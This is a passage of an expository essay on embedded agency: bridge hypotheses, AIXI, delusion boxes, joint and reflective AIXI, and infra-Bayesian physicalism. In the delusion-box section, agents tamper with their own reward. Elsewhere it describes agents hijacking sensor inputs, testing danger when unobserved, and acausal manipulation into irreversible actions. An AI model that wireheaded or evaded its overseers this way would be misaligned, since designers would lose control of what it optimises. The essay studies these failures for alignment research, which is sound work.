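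An axiom is even more dangerous when the hardware changes. Bensinger mentions an agent that extends its visual cortex onto new hardware and begins to have radically new kinds of experiences. A rule that was accurate for the old hardware may not cover the new hardware. With a revisable bridge hypothesis, the agent can at least learn, although Bensinger admits he is relying on the hope that someone can build a learner robust enough to recover quickly from mistaken bridges.

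Death is a special case. In a comment below *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger says that a complete bridge hypothesis for an agent that can die should specify which physical states go with having no data at all. The agent can revise this part when it learns something new about death, but not after dying, so it must get it right in advance. (AIXI's inability to do this is one of his complaints about it.)

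### Could Cai manage without a bridge?

Another commenter on the original essay regards bridge rules as a convenience. Cai could write each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs colours, with or without a separate bridge. Both versions would make the same predictions, so the commenter argues that the division into world and bridge reflects how some minds prefer to organise their models, not a fact about the universe.

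This seems right for prediction. A program that goes from tiles to colours has to contain the translation somewhere, but it doesn't have to label the part that translates. Separating out that part becomes useful when an agent has to do more than predict. If someone replaces the robot's camera, a robot with a separate bridge can revise the bridge and keep everything it knows about lamps. A program that has to keep the west tile white needs to know what its hypotheses imply about the tile, which it can't get from a list of predicted colours. An agent that had no such goals and whose hardware never changed could perhaps treat the bridge as the commenter does.

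Another worry is that bridges bring back the Cartesian split between agent and world. A third commenter imagines an AI made of gears and pulleys. It senses and acts, but it is hard to say which gears belong to its internal information processing. We could label some gears as the inside to help us understand the machine, but that boundary would be a feature of our description. A bridge seems to need a real boundary, since it must have something to connect.

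In the sequel, Bensinger replies that an agent can use two kinds of representation, hypotheses and incoming data, without believing in two kinds of substance. He notes that having only one Earth doesn't make one leg best for walking on it. Without hypotheses, he says, Cai would see colours but never consider what they predicted. Without incoming data, its world models would never change. With both but no bridge between them, it would collect data and then discard them.

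This answers the charge of dualism but not the question about the gears. Bensinger mentions that Alex Flint had raised a similar worry about the line between self and world, and explains that he is more concerned with an agent's ability to reduce its own mental states to physics than with a third party's attempt to do so. Cai already has its data, in the form of colours, and has to learn which physical events they correspond to. Someone looking at the machine from outside doesn't have the colours, so they would first have to find the part that revises beliefs and the part that supplies it with data. The bridge hypothesis provides no way to do this, because it starts from the data.

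The last objection is that an agent with complete physical knowledge of itself should not need bridges. If the world is purely physical, a perfect model of it should be purely physical too. Bensinger agrees that such an agent might well stop believing that sensations are fundamentally different from matter. But he expects both ways of describing them to remain useful, just as people still talk about thoughts and feelings even though the science of the mind has weakened dualism. An agent's perceptions and hypotheses have different functions, and he suggests that trying to merge them might make no sense. An agent that failed to represent this difference would make systematic mistakes about its own reasoning.

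A complete self-model may also be impossible. Bensinger argues that an agent cannot represent the whole of itself at once, because the representation would have to include a representation of itself, and so on without end. Commenters pointed to quines, programs that output their own source code. He and others replied that source code leaves out most of the machine's state, such as the voltages in its circuits and the contents of its memory. One commenter then described a program with no outside input that could work out its full state at any time by simulating itself. To identify its physical state, however, the program would also need a bridge rule that maps its bits to physical states.

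None of this proves that bridges are necessary. Bensinger says that a single kind of process could perhaps replace both perceptions and expectations, but he doesn't know what it would look like. The only candidate he mentions is updateless decision theory, which doesn't update hypotheses at all, and he says he doesn't understand it well enough to judge.

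## AIXI: an agent whose input channel is given in advance

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal model of a learner that begins with almost no knowledge of its environment. Unlike Cai, which had to guess what its colours stood for, AIXI has no separate task of interpreting its inputs, because its definition starts from a stream of symbols and covers only the choice of actions. If any agent can work out the bridge between its inputs and the world through ordinary learning, AIXI should be able to, since it considers every computable environment and has unlimited computing time.

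### The formula

At each step t, AIXI sends out an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which contains an observation and a reward rₜ. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define its choice by a rule that amounts to

aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_eₜ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q that outputs the percepts e₁…eₘ when it receives the actions a₁…aₘ.

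The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program representing a candidate environment, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight under the simplicity prior. Only programs that reproduce every percept so far are included, so AIXI learns by dropping those that don't. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until step m, the horizon beyond which AIXI ignores rewards. The sums over percepts average over what the environment might send. The maxima represent AIXI's later choices, which are assumed to be the best available. The "arg max" selects the action with the highest total.

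Suppose that only two programs remain for a robot that can press a switch or wait. Under the first, which is 10 bits long, pressing earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns 0. Under the second, which is 12 bits long, the rewards are reversed. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The robot has two steps left. It will learn from the first reward which program is right, and can then collect a certain reward of 1 on the second step. Pressing now gives an expected total reward of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and waiting gives 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the robot presses.

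The real formula ranges over infinitely many programs. No computer can evaluate it, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce the required output. AIXI therefore cannot be one of the programs it considers.

### A bridge inside every program

In this formula, an observation is whatever value eₜ takes. AIXI doesn't infer that it has an input tape or where the tape is. Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) treats this as a bridge axiom, like the colour code a designer might have fixed for Cai. If a program writes "3", AIXI treats the output as a prediction that it will receive "3".

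A program that represents the robot's room has to simulate the lamp, the light and the chip, find the memory buffer among the simulated matter, and copy its contents to the output. The instructions for finding and copying are a bridge rule, although they aren't labeled as one in the program. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel expect this rule and its counterpart for the agent's actions to take more bits than the laws of physics.

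The hidden bridge can attach to any link in the chain. Suppose one program uses 900 bits to find the lamp and another uses 1,000 to find the buffer. While the equipment works, both predict the same percepts, and the lamp program is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. When a pixel sticks, the lamp program predicts incorrectly, and AIXI drops it in favour of the buffer program. So AIXI can learn which physical event its symbols correspond to, but only as far as the difference affects the symbols.

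Someone who builds an approximation to AIXI has to choose a wire to serve as the tape. In Bensinger's dialogue, a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia suggests attaching a scanner that reads the states of the machine's own transistors. Hutter's equations allow this because they don't restrict what the designer feeds into the channel.

### What a thousand-bit bridge costs

A 1,000-bit bridge divides a program's prior weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI extends, proved a bound on prediction errors that makes even this penalty seem small. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives a rough version of the bound, in which a predictor makes about as many errors as there are bits in the true program.

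The proof is short if each percept is a single bit and the environment is deterministic. The predictor always chooses the bit predicted by programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. Each time it is wrong, those programs are eliminated, so at least half of the weight is removed. The total weight is at most 1 at the start, so after k errors it is at most 2^(−k). The true program is never eliminated, so the total is always at least that program's weight, 2^(−ℓ). Therefore 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 2^(−k), which means k ≤ ℓ.

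If the bridge takes 1,000 bits to specify and everything else takes 500, AIXI makes at most 500 prediction errors without the bridge and 1,500 with it. The bridge therefore adds at most 1,000 errors over the agent's whole life. At one bit per second, that is less than seventeen minutes of wrong predictions in total. One black-and-white image from a one-megapixel camera contains a million bits, a thousand times as many.

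This is the best defence of leaving the agent to learn the bridge. Kosoy and Appel, who reject AIXI's framework, also accept that a bridge takes few bits to describe compared with the state of the universe. But we can't tell from the bound when the errors will occur or how much harm they will do. The bound also applies only to percepts that AIXI actually receives. If AIXI wrongly believes that pressing a switch would be disastrous, it may never press it, and then no percept will correct the belief.

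### Passwords and clumps of dust

Kosoy and Appel reply to this defence that practical algorithms learn much more slowly than Solomonoff's ideal predictor. One of their examples is Thompson sampling, which chooses among options with unknown payoffs by picking each with the probability that it is the best. A known bound on the time this method needs to reach a given level of performance grows with the square of the initial uncertainty, measured in bits, so a bridge that triples the uncertainty makes the bound nine times as large.

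They also describe a game in which an agent must enter an n-digit password and receives a reward only if every digit is right. A six-digit password takes only about 20 bits to specify, but an agent that tries passwords one by one needs about 500,000 attempts on average. Meanwhile, it could predict its percepts almost perfectly by expecting "no reward" after every attempt. Making few prediction errors therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will do well.

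The objection applies to learning in general, and bridges are only one reason it is slow. A designer could shorten the search by giving the agent a lot of prior information about its hardware. Kosoy and Appel also say that they have not yet proved better learning bounds for their own theory. But they point out that AIXI has an odd starting point, because it initially considers itself about as likely to be a random clump of dust in space as a robot's computer. Specifying a bridge to either takes about the same number of bits. A human engineer would dismiss the dust at once because nothing in it could do the calculating, but AIXI has to wait for the data to rule it out.

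### A towel over the camera

If someone throws a towel over the robot's camera, every pixel goes black. This event is very complicated to describe in terms of particles but very simple to describe in terms of percepts. Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI will therefore give too much probability to the event having strange consequences. A program that follows ordinary physics until all the pixels are black, and then does something else entirely, is only a few bits longer than one that follows ordinary physics throughout.

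Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exception giving the maximum reward forever after darkness adds 10 bits to a program, and one giving no reward forever after darkness adds 12. The programs with these exceptions have 1/1,024 and 1/4,096 of the weight of the program without exceptions. If the robot normally earns 0.5 per step, the maximum is 1 and a million steps remain, the first exception adds about 488 to the expected reward from covering the lens and the second subtracts about 122. The difference of 366 is far more than the robot could lose in one dark step, so it looks for a towel to cover the lens. If the programming language made the second exception shorter than the first, the robot would avoid darkness instead.

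If a robot covers its camera with a towel and survives, every program that predicted something strange for the first dark image has failed, and the error bound limits how often this sort of surprise can occur. A robot that avoids the dark never performs this test. Even after the test, some remaining programs make exceptions for an all-white image, a chequerboard or the second dark image. A simplicity prior over physical laws would not treat darkness at one camera as special, since it is a minor event in the physics of the room.

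### Simulators with a shorter bridge

The next objection is more speculative. Kosoy and Appel imagine a powerful Cartesian agent called Kappa in our universe and another agent, Mu, in a hypothetical universe. If Mu wants to influence our world, it can simulate Kappa's environment and write the simulated percepts somewhere easy to describe. The hypothesis that Kappa is in Mu's simulation then has a very simple bridge rule. If this hypothesis is 100 bits shorter in total than the true one, Kappa will consider it about 10³⁰ times as probable.

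Both hypotheses predict the same percepts until a moment that Mu chooses. Mu could then make its simulation predict a large reward for Kappa if Kappa takes some irreversible action that serves Mu's purposes in our universe. Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal attack, because Mu never has causal contact with Kappa. The error bound doesn't protect Kappa, because one wrong prediction is enough to cause the irreversible action.

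Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that Kappa would have to work out in some detail what Mu wanted. Kappa would need a good theory of which agents exist in other possible universes and what they are trying to do. Kosoy and Appel also don't show that any such hypothesis would be shorter than the true one, since it would have to specify the laws of Mu's universe and pick out this simulation from all the others that its inhabitants run. The argument does show that a prior that counts the bits in a bridge can favour a universe just because the agent's data are easy to find there.

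### The anvil problem

AIXI's environment can affect it only by sending percepts, but a real machine can also suffer damage that never passes through its sensors. Bensinger, who attributes many of the arguments in his dialogue to Yudkowsky, asks what AIXI would expect if it dropped an anvil on its head. He thinks it might expect to go on seeing the laboratory, or suppose that it could lift heavier objects by telepathy without a clumsy body in the way. Every program AIXI considers produces percepts, and its formula is written as if AIXI will always be there to choose the next action.

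Xia first suggests reducing AIXI's reward whenever it gets close to danger. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict what its trainers consider dangerous, so it would be unprepared for hazards they hadn't foreseen. It could also notice that the punishments stop when nobody's hand is near the button, and then go to the cliff edge alone to see what happens. Xia then proposes a long training phase in which engineers make small, harmless changes to the hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that one arm slows down. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn how such changes affect its percepts but would still calculate every future action as if its memory and reasoning were intact.

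Finally, Xia proposes adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can predict the end of its data. Bensinger objects that any program that produces years of complicated percepts and then stops at the anvil will be longer than some program that continues. Xia points out that a good predictor seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger thinks an agent's experiences before it jumps off a cliff are unlikely to form such a convenient pattern.

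AIXI can represent the end of its data to some extent. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the probabilities in this theory may add up to less than one because the interaction can stop. A correct prediction about the anvil also may not need extra bits. For example, a program could simulate the room and copy the voltage at the buffer's location. When the simulated anvil crushes the buffer, that voltage falls to zero, so the program outputs zeros, including zero reward, without any special rule for death. An agent that had learned this program would have a reason to leave the anvil alone.

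This reply doesn't address damage that leaves the channel working. Suppose a magnet alters the robot's calculations while its camera and buffer stay intact. AIXI's formula still assumes that AIXI will make the best choices later, so AIXI can't anticipate that it will soon make bad ones. It also can't anticipate that an upgrade would improve its choices.

A commenter on the dialogue suggests letting several such agents observe one another, so that when an anvil destroys one, the rest learn to be careful. Another commenter answers that for AIXI, the destruction of a twin is just a new percept. Bensinger similarly argues that he can conclude a drug will affect him because it affects people like him, whereas nothing in AIXI's definition lets it count itself among the agents it sees.

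### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau consider what happens when an agent can control its own input. They divide the environment into an inner environment and a device they call the delusion box, through which every observation passes to the agent. The agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with another.

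They ask which of four agents would use the box. All four resemble AIXI but have different goals. (Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments", since not all of them are strict proofs.)

The reinforcement-learning agent is designed to maximize reward, which is part of its observation, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does this at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it would otherwise expect. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. This agent can leave the rest of its observations unchanged and continue to observe the world.

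The goal-seeking agent wants a certain sequence of observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the agent would need ten steps to get the sequence without the box and four steps with it, it uses the box once it assigns a probability above 2⁴⁻¹⁰, or 1/64, to the box's existence. The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it makes the box produce monotonous observations. These two agents cut themselves off from the world because they have to replace the observations that come from the inner environment.

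The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. It learns little from the box's output because it wrote the program that produces it, and it can't learn about the inner environment while the box replaces its observations. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that the agent will not use the box consistently. Their argument applies to a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

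Formally, all four agents have goals defined on the history of actions and observations, not on the world itself. The knowledge-seeking agent differs from the other three in that the value of an observation to it depends on where the observation came from. If a robot's goal is a high number in its buffer, a number it wrote there itself is as good as one the lamp caused, but if its goal is to find out about the lamp, the number it wrote is useless.

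Most people who build a robot to keep a lamp lit want the lamp to be on, rather than a high number or knowledge. For this reason, Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's goal on its model of the environment. "Wireheading" usually means seizing control of one's own reward signal. A lamp robot with a goal defined this way would not rewrite its buffer, because its model predicts that the lamp would stay dark.

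This solution depends on the bridge. If the robot's model contains the fixed rule that the buffer reads high exactly when the lamp is lit, then the model implies that writing a high number will light the lamp, and the robot will use the box for that purpose. It needs a model in which the buffer's reading can fail to match the state of the lamp. Hibbard accepts that his proposal requires an accurate model, and adds that an agent without one will have simpler problems. A designer also has to specify which part of the model represents the lamp, and the programs that AIXI considers don't come with labeled parts.

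### Letting the environment compute the agent

A year later, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) tried to remove the barrier between agent and environment altogether. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which could then read and rewrite both. A separate device still ran the code. The environment could put information directly into the agent's memory, so the theory no longer needed a special protocol for exchanging actions and observations. They then removed the separate device, so that the environment itself computed the agent.

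The result is a formula for the value of a history:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here πₜ is the string of bits that makes up the agent at step t, ρ gives the probability that the environment will turn the earlier strings into πₜ, u is the utility of the history, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial string π₁ with the highest value among all strings up to a given length. The formula contains no actions or observations.

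The anvil poses no special problem here. In one of Orseau and Ring's examples, the agent is a pattern of cells in a cellular automaton, and its utility is 1 for each step that a part called its heart survives. If one initial program keeps the heart intact with probability 0.9 at each step and another with probability 0.99, the heart survives for an expected 9 and 99 steps respectively, so the second program is better. The program doesn't need a concept of death, because the comparison takes place outside it.

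But the formula no longer identifies anything as the agent's observations. Orseau and Ring say that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or vanish after the first step, and that πₜ is then best understood as a window onto whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates. They list "where is the boundary between the agent and its environment?" among the questions their framework lets people discuss, but don't answer it. The setup also remains partly Cartesian because the programmers choose π₁ from outside the environment, using a ρ and a u that they supply, though Orseau and Ring note that real programmers are part of the environment too.

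Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. In a different criticism, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that a self-modifying agent may run into problems of self-reference if it regards its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. Using a model based on formal logic, they show that simple approaches can let such an agent put off an important task forever.

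### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter make a much smaller change. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs that the environment receives from outside. Their "joint AIXI" predicts the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… with a single universal distribution, so the same program must account for both the actions and the percepts. When joint AIXI acts, the programs that predicted the action gain weight relative to those that did not. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world, which ordinary AIXI never does.

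The first results are negative. In the simplest environment studied, each percept copies the last action, as if a lamp lit up exactly when the robot pressed the switch. AIXI soon learns this whatever actions it takes. But on some sequences of actions, too irregular for any program to generate, joint AIXI never settles into predicting the copy with near certainty. The total probability it gives to the correct percepts shrinks towards zero.

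The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. Dividing each by their sum corrects this, and the corrected version eventually learns any deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. It is still unknown whether it also learns random environments.

Together, these results explain the failure in the copying environment. Because the corrected version learns to copy, the uncorrected one can't be giving much probability to the wrong percept in the long run. The missing probability must belong to the possibility that no percept comes at all, so even with a perfectly regular lamp, the agent keeps assigning probability to its data being about to end.

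Wyeth and Hutter caution that the bad sequences may never occur in practice, since joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might not choose the ones in those sequences. But they haven't shown that it behaves well in ordinary environments. The change makes little difference to what counts as an observation. Joint AIXI can learn a program that describes the machine that produces its actions, but its definition still fixes which places in the sequence hold percepts.

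### Predicting oneself

Joint AIXI has trouble partly because no program it considers can generate the agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter favour another repair, reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed. It adds programs that can consult a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can also consult it. The agent is then one of the things it can form hypotheses about. Reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would handle improvements to its own hardware.

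In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build agents that predict both their percepts and their own actions. Each agent's hypotheses are about "universes" that include both the agent and its surroundings. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, even when its surroundings include other agents that are also learning.

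These agents can reason from their own case to similar agents and back, which Bensinger complained AIXI could not do. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so a simplicity prior gives it a higher probability. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When such an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, it can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

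The agent still receives its percepts through an interface that the theory supplies. In the earlier example of a robot whose program also runs in a second robot, the theory of Meulemans and colleagues lets the first robot learn that the second exists and predict what it will do. But the first robot doesn't have to discover which camera's images are its percepts, because the images in its history already come from its own camera.

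## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: finding the agent's inputs by finding its program

An agent that knows its own source code might be able to work out which events are its observations. It could take a hypothesis about the physical universe, search that universe for places where its code runs, and count the inputs the code receives there as its observations. A robot, for example, would identify its camera by locating its program and finding where the program's inputs come from. Kosoy and Appel developed this idea into a mathematical theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. They published it in late 2021, according to AXRP's *14* (2022), a podcast interview with Kosoy.

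### Two forerunners

Updateless decision theory, the only candidate Bensinger mentioned for doing without bridges, already contains a version of this idea. An updateless agent chooses in advance which output it will give for each possible input. Vladimir Slepnev explained how such an agent would find its inputs in the comments on *Building Phenomenological Bridges*.

In this account, the agent has a prior over world programs, each of which computes a whole universe. One might be a cellular automaton that contains a computer whose operating system runs the agent. The world program doesn't mark which part of the universe is the agent, and the agent does not know what a transistor is. But it has a description of itself as a program with inputs and outputs, which it gets by quining.

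The agent then tries to prove theorems of the form "if the agent program implements this mapping, the world program behaves in that way". Suppose our robot considers pressing the switch when its input is "dark" and waiting when its input is "light". To prove that this mapping will keep the lamp lit, it may find events in the world program that it can interpret as "dark" and "press", and show that they depend on each other as the mapping requires. These events will be voltages in certain transistors, so the robot finds its hardware while proving something about the lamp. If the world program contains two copies of the robot, the search can find both.

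Slepnev saw a serious problem with defining the agent's goal. The theorems are about the basic level of the world program, so the goal has to be defined at that level too, and nobody knows what a paperclip looks like there. Another commenter suggested defining the goal by the output of a module that recognises paperclips. Slepnev answered that this would require a mathematical model of how agents get their perceptions, and that the agent might hijack the module's inputs instead of making paperclips.

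The other forerunner is an October 2017 essay by Caspar Oesterheld, to which Treutlein's *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017) links under the same title. Behaviourists in psychology describe a mind by its responses to stimuli. A behaviourist test for programs would check only whether a physical process gives the right output for each input. Two methods of sorting a list would then count as the same program, even though their intermediate steps differ. The searcher would not have to match every line of code with a part of the machine. But the test makes the input's location less definite, because a process that starts at the lens and one that starts at the buffer can both pass, given a suitable translation of light into numbers.

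### Uncertainty about physics and about programs

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent can be uncertain about what programs output as well as about the physical world. The theory starts with a finite list of programs. A computational universe y assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. Most of these assignments are wrong. In one of them, the program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 42. An agent with limited time cannot rule out all the wrong ones.

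The physical side is a finite set Φ of possible physical states, where a state x may be the whole history of a universe. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe tiles and another atoms. (A quantum universe does not fit this description directly, because its state is not a probability distribution over definite states. Kosoy and Appel first listed this as an open problem and later added a note that there is a solution.)

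A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about computations and physics. It is a set of what Kosoy and Appel call contributions, rather than a single probability distribution over pairs (y, x). A contribution gives each pair a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most one. The set must contain at least one ordinary probability distribution. It must also be closed, meaning that it includes its limits, and convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. Finally, lowering any of the weights in a member must give another member. The agent does not consider any member more likely than another, and it judges a plan by the largest expected loss under any member.

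"Infra-Bayesian" refers to this use of sets of distributions in place of single ones. Kosoy uses sets because an agent inside the universe cannot hold a full description of something larger than itself, so it should not expect any one distribution it can write down to be right.

### The bridge transform

Infra-Bayesian physicalism determines which programs a universe runs by what the universe's physical state depends on. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Marcus Ogren's exposition and revision of the theory, gives the example of multiplying 7 by 9. The universe does not run this computation if nobody enters it into a working calculator or works it out in their head, no 63 objects ever lie in seven rows of nine, and nothing else in the universe depends on the answer.

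The bridge transform makes this precise. It takes a hypothesis Θ about pairs (y, x) and returns a set Br(Θ) of contributions over triples (y, α, x). The new item α is a set of computational universes, namely those that the physical state leaves open. If every member of α gives the same output for a program, the universe runs that program. Kosoy and Appel's definition is that a contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if

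1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α, and
2. for every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ.

The expression in the second condition applies three operations, from right to left. First, (s × id)∗ replaces each y with s(y) and moves its weight with it, leaving α and x unchanged. Next, χ deletes the weight on any triple whose new y is not in α. Then pr drops α, which leaves a contribution over pairs. The original hypothesis must already contain this contribution. In other words, if α leaves two computational universes open, exchanging one for the other must not conflict with what the agent believes about physics.

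Kosoy and Appel admit that this intuition did not lead them to the definition, which they justify mostly by its mathematical properties.

### One program with one bit of output

The smallest example has a single program that outputs 0 or 1, so Γ = {0, 1}. The physical world is a lamp. In the first physics, the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if the output is 0, so it records the output. The agent has no idea which value the program outputs, so Θ contains every contribution over the pairs (0, off) and (1, on). In the second physics, the lamp is always off, and Θ contains every contribution over (0, off) and (1, off).

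We test a triple by giving it a weight of one and applying the second condition. The decisive function s is the one that maps every output to 0.

| Physics | Triple | After changing the output to 0 | In Br(Θ)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp records output | (1, {1}, on) | deleted, as 0 is not in {1} | yes |
| Lamp records output | (1, {0, 1}, on) | (0, on), which Θ excludes | no |
| Lamp always off | (1, {0, 1}, off) | (0, off), which Θ allows | yes |
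| Lamp always off | (1, {1}, off) | deleted, as 0 is not in {1} | yes |

In the first physics, α can contain only the actual output, so the universe must run the program. In the second, α may contain both outputs, so the universe need not run the program, though the last row shows that it still might. Kosoy and Appel accept this possibility because a closer look at the lamp could reveal a tiny feature, such as a flicker, that depends on the program.

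The transform also handles unreliable records. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The weight on "off and not running" can't exceed the probability that the lamp is off, either when the output is 1 or after it is changed to 0. Those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, so the limit is 0.1. In the same way, the weight on "on and not running" can't exceed 0.9 or 0.2, so the limit is 0.2. The highest possible probability that the universe does not run the program is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, this maximum equals the overlap between the two distributions over physical states.

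### Why one probability distribution is not enough

Suppose an ordinary Bayesian agent considers the lamp that is always off and gives each output a probability of 0.5. Its hypothesis contains this one distribution and the contributions below it. The transform rejects the following contribution, even though the lamp does not depend on the program and we would therefore expect the transform to allow that the program is not running. The contribution has a weight of 0.5 on each output, and 0.1 of the weight on output 0 belongs to the triple (0, {0, 1}, off). The function that turns every output into 1 moves this 0.1 to output 1, which then has 0.6, but the hypothesis allows only 0.5.

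The same happens with any amount other than 0.1. As long as the weights add up to one, all of the weight must go to triples in which the program runs. Contributions with a lower total can give some weight to triples in which it does not run, which is presumably why Kosoy says that all programs are always running only "more or less". An agent can meaningfully ask whether physics depends on a program's output only if it has not already settled how probable each output is.

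Ordinary probability also distorts the comparison of actions. To evaluate an action, the theory keeps only the contributions in which the agent's program chooses it and takes the largest expected loss. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to pressing the switch and 0.1 to waiting, and either action would lead to a loss of 10. The contributions kept for pressing have a total weight of at most 0.9, so the largest expected loss is 9, while those for waiting have a total weight of at most 0.1, so the largest expected loss is 1. Waiting looks better only because the robot thought it unlikely, and an action it thought impossible would appear to have no loss. If the hypothesis instead contains a full distribution for each action, both have an expected loss of 10.

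### From a bit to an observation

Now let the program be the robot's own, which Kosoy and Appel call G. Its input is "light" or "dark", and its output is "press" or "wait". There are four computational universes, one for each way G could assign outputs to the two inputs. Suppose that under some hypothesis, the robot's arm moves if G outputs "press" for "light" and stays still otherwise.

If the arm moves, two of the four computational universes remain possible. In both, G outputs "press" on "light", but its output on "dark" differs between them. The universe therefore runs G on "light" and need not run it on "dark", so "light" is the robot's observation. Kosoy and Appel prove a more general result. They translate an ordinary Cartesian environment into a physicalist hypothesis and show that the universe runs the agent's program on exactly those histories that occur, and that each policy has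 the same loss as in the original environment. The result requires that the environment does not simulate the agent in situations that never arise.

This settles some of the earlier cases. If an intruder writes a high number into the buffer and the program responds to it, the robot has observed that number, whatever the lamp was doing. If a stray particle turns 250 into 122 in the cache and the robot behaves according to G's output for 122, it has observed 122. If half of the calculation used one number and half used the other, the result may not match G's output for any input, in which case the robot observed nothing at that step.

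But the theory identifies only the content of the observation, not which physical event it is. The buffer, the cache and the register all carry 122 to the program's reply, and the definition doesn't select one of them. Kosoy and Appel drop the physical state x after applying the transform, before they evaluate any policy. They have to do this to combine hypotheses with different sets Φ. A commenter asked why the theory needs Φ if Φ drops out. Kosoy answered that the prior over hypotheses matters and that Φ may be needed to state it, though she thought the theory might be reformulated without Φ.

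### Real memories and planted ones

A robot usually has a history of actions and observations, but someone could start a copy of its program with an invented history already in memory. Updateless decision theory makes the robot responsible for what all such copies do. Kosoy and Appel object that an agent cannot learn if it has to plan for every false memory someone might give it, because learning depends on trusting one's memory.

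In their version, the agent takes responsibility for its action on a history only if the universe ran G at every earlier step of that history and G chose the actions the history contains. The history must also agree with what the agent's computer would return when working correctly. Suppose the robot's program, G, always begins by pressing the switch. A copy that wakes up with the memory "I waited, and then I saw light" has a planted memory, because G would not have begun by waiting. The robot can ignore this case when planning.

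A memory can pass this test and still be false. If the intruder plants "I pressed, and then I saw light" when the lamp had stayed dark, the memory passes because the universe ran G at the first step and G chose to press. The test checks the remembered actions, not whether a lamp produced the remembered light. A simulation that runs the robot's program from the beginning passes for the same reason. Kosoy and Appel accept that an agent that runs simulations of itself should expect to experience them.

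Copies also allow the agent to have several conflicting observations. If the universe runs one copy of G that receives "light" and another that receives "dark", neither input is the robot's only true observation. Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent that thinks in Cartesian terms might need an additional theory to predict which copy's experiences it will have.

### Where the bridge went

Kosoy and Appel say that their hypotheses describe physical states rather than the agent's actions and observations, and so need no bridge rules. The agent should then no longer expect strange consequences from a towel over the camera. Because the agent knows it is the program G, it also doesn't need data to rule out being a clump of dust.

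An infra-Bayesian physicalist hypothesis still needs a link between computation and physics, although no part of it copies a buffer to an output tape. In the robot example, the link was the claim that the arm moves according to G's reply to "light". Somebody had to put that claim into Θ, or the agent had to derive it from more basic laws, as Slepnev's agent does when it proves theorems about transistors. Finding the link is much the same task as finding the bridge. The advantage of the new theory is that the link has to be a real dependence of physics on the program, whereas a Cartesian bridge can attach the agent's data to any pattern.

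It is hard to say whether the link is shorter to state than a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel expect no penalty in description length, but they list defining a natural simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses as future research. Until someone defines one, nobody can compare the two lengths. They also point out that a Cartesian learner could imitate a selfish physicalist agent if given a peculiar prior, and that writing down this prior would require the agent's source code. So part of the saving comes from giving the agent its code without counting the code's length.

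The list of programs must include the agent's own program. If the agent knows how to calculate another program's output from that of a program already on the list, adding the other program does not change the result. Kosoy and Appel also show that ignoring some of the programs makes the results less informative but does not make them contradict the results for the full list.

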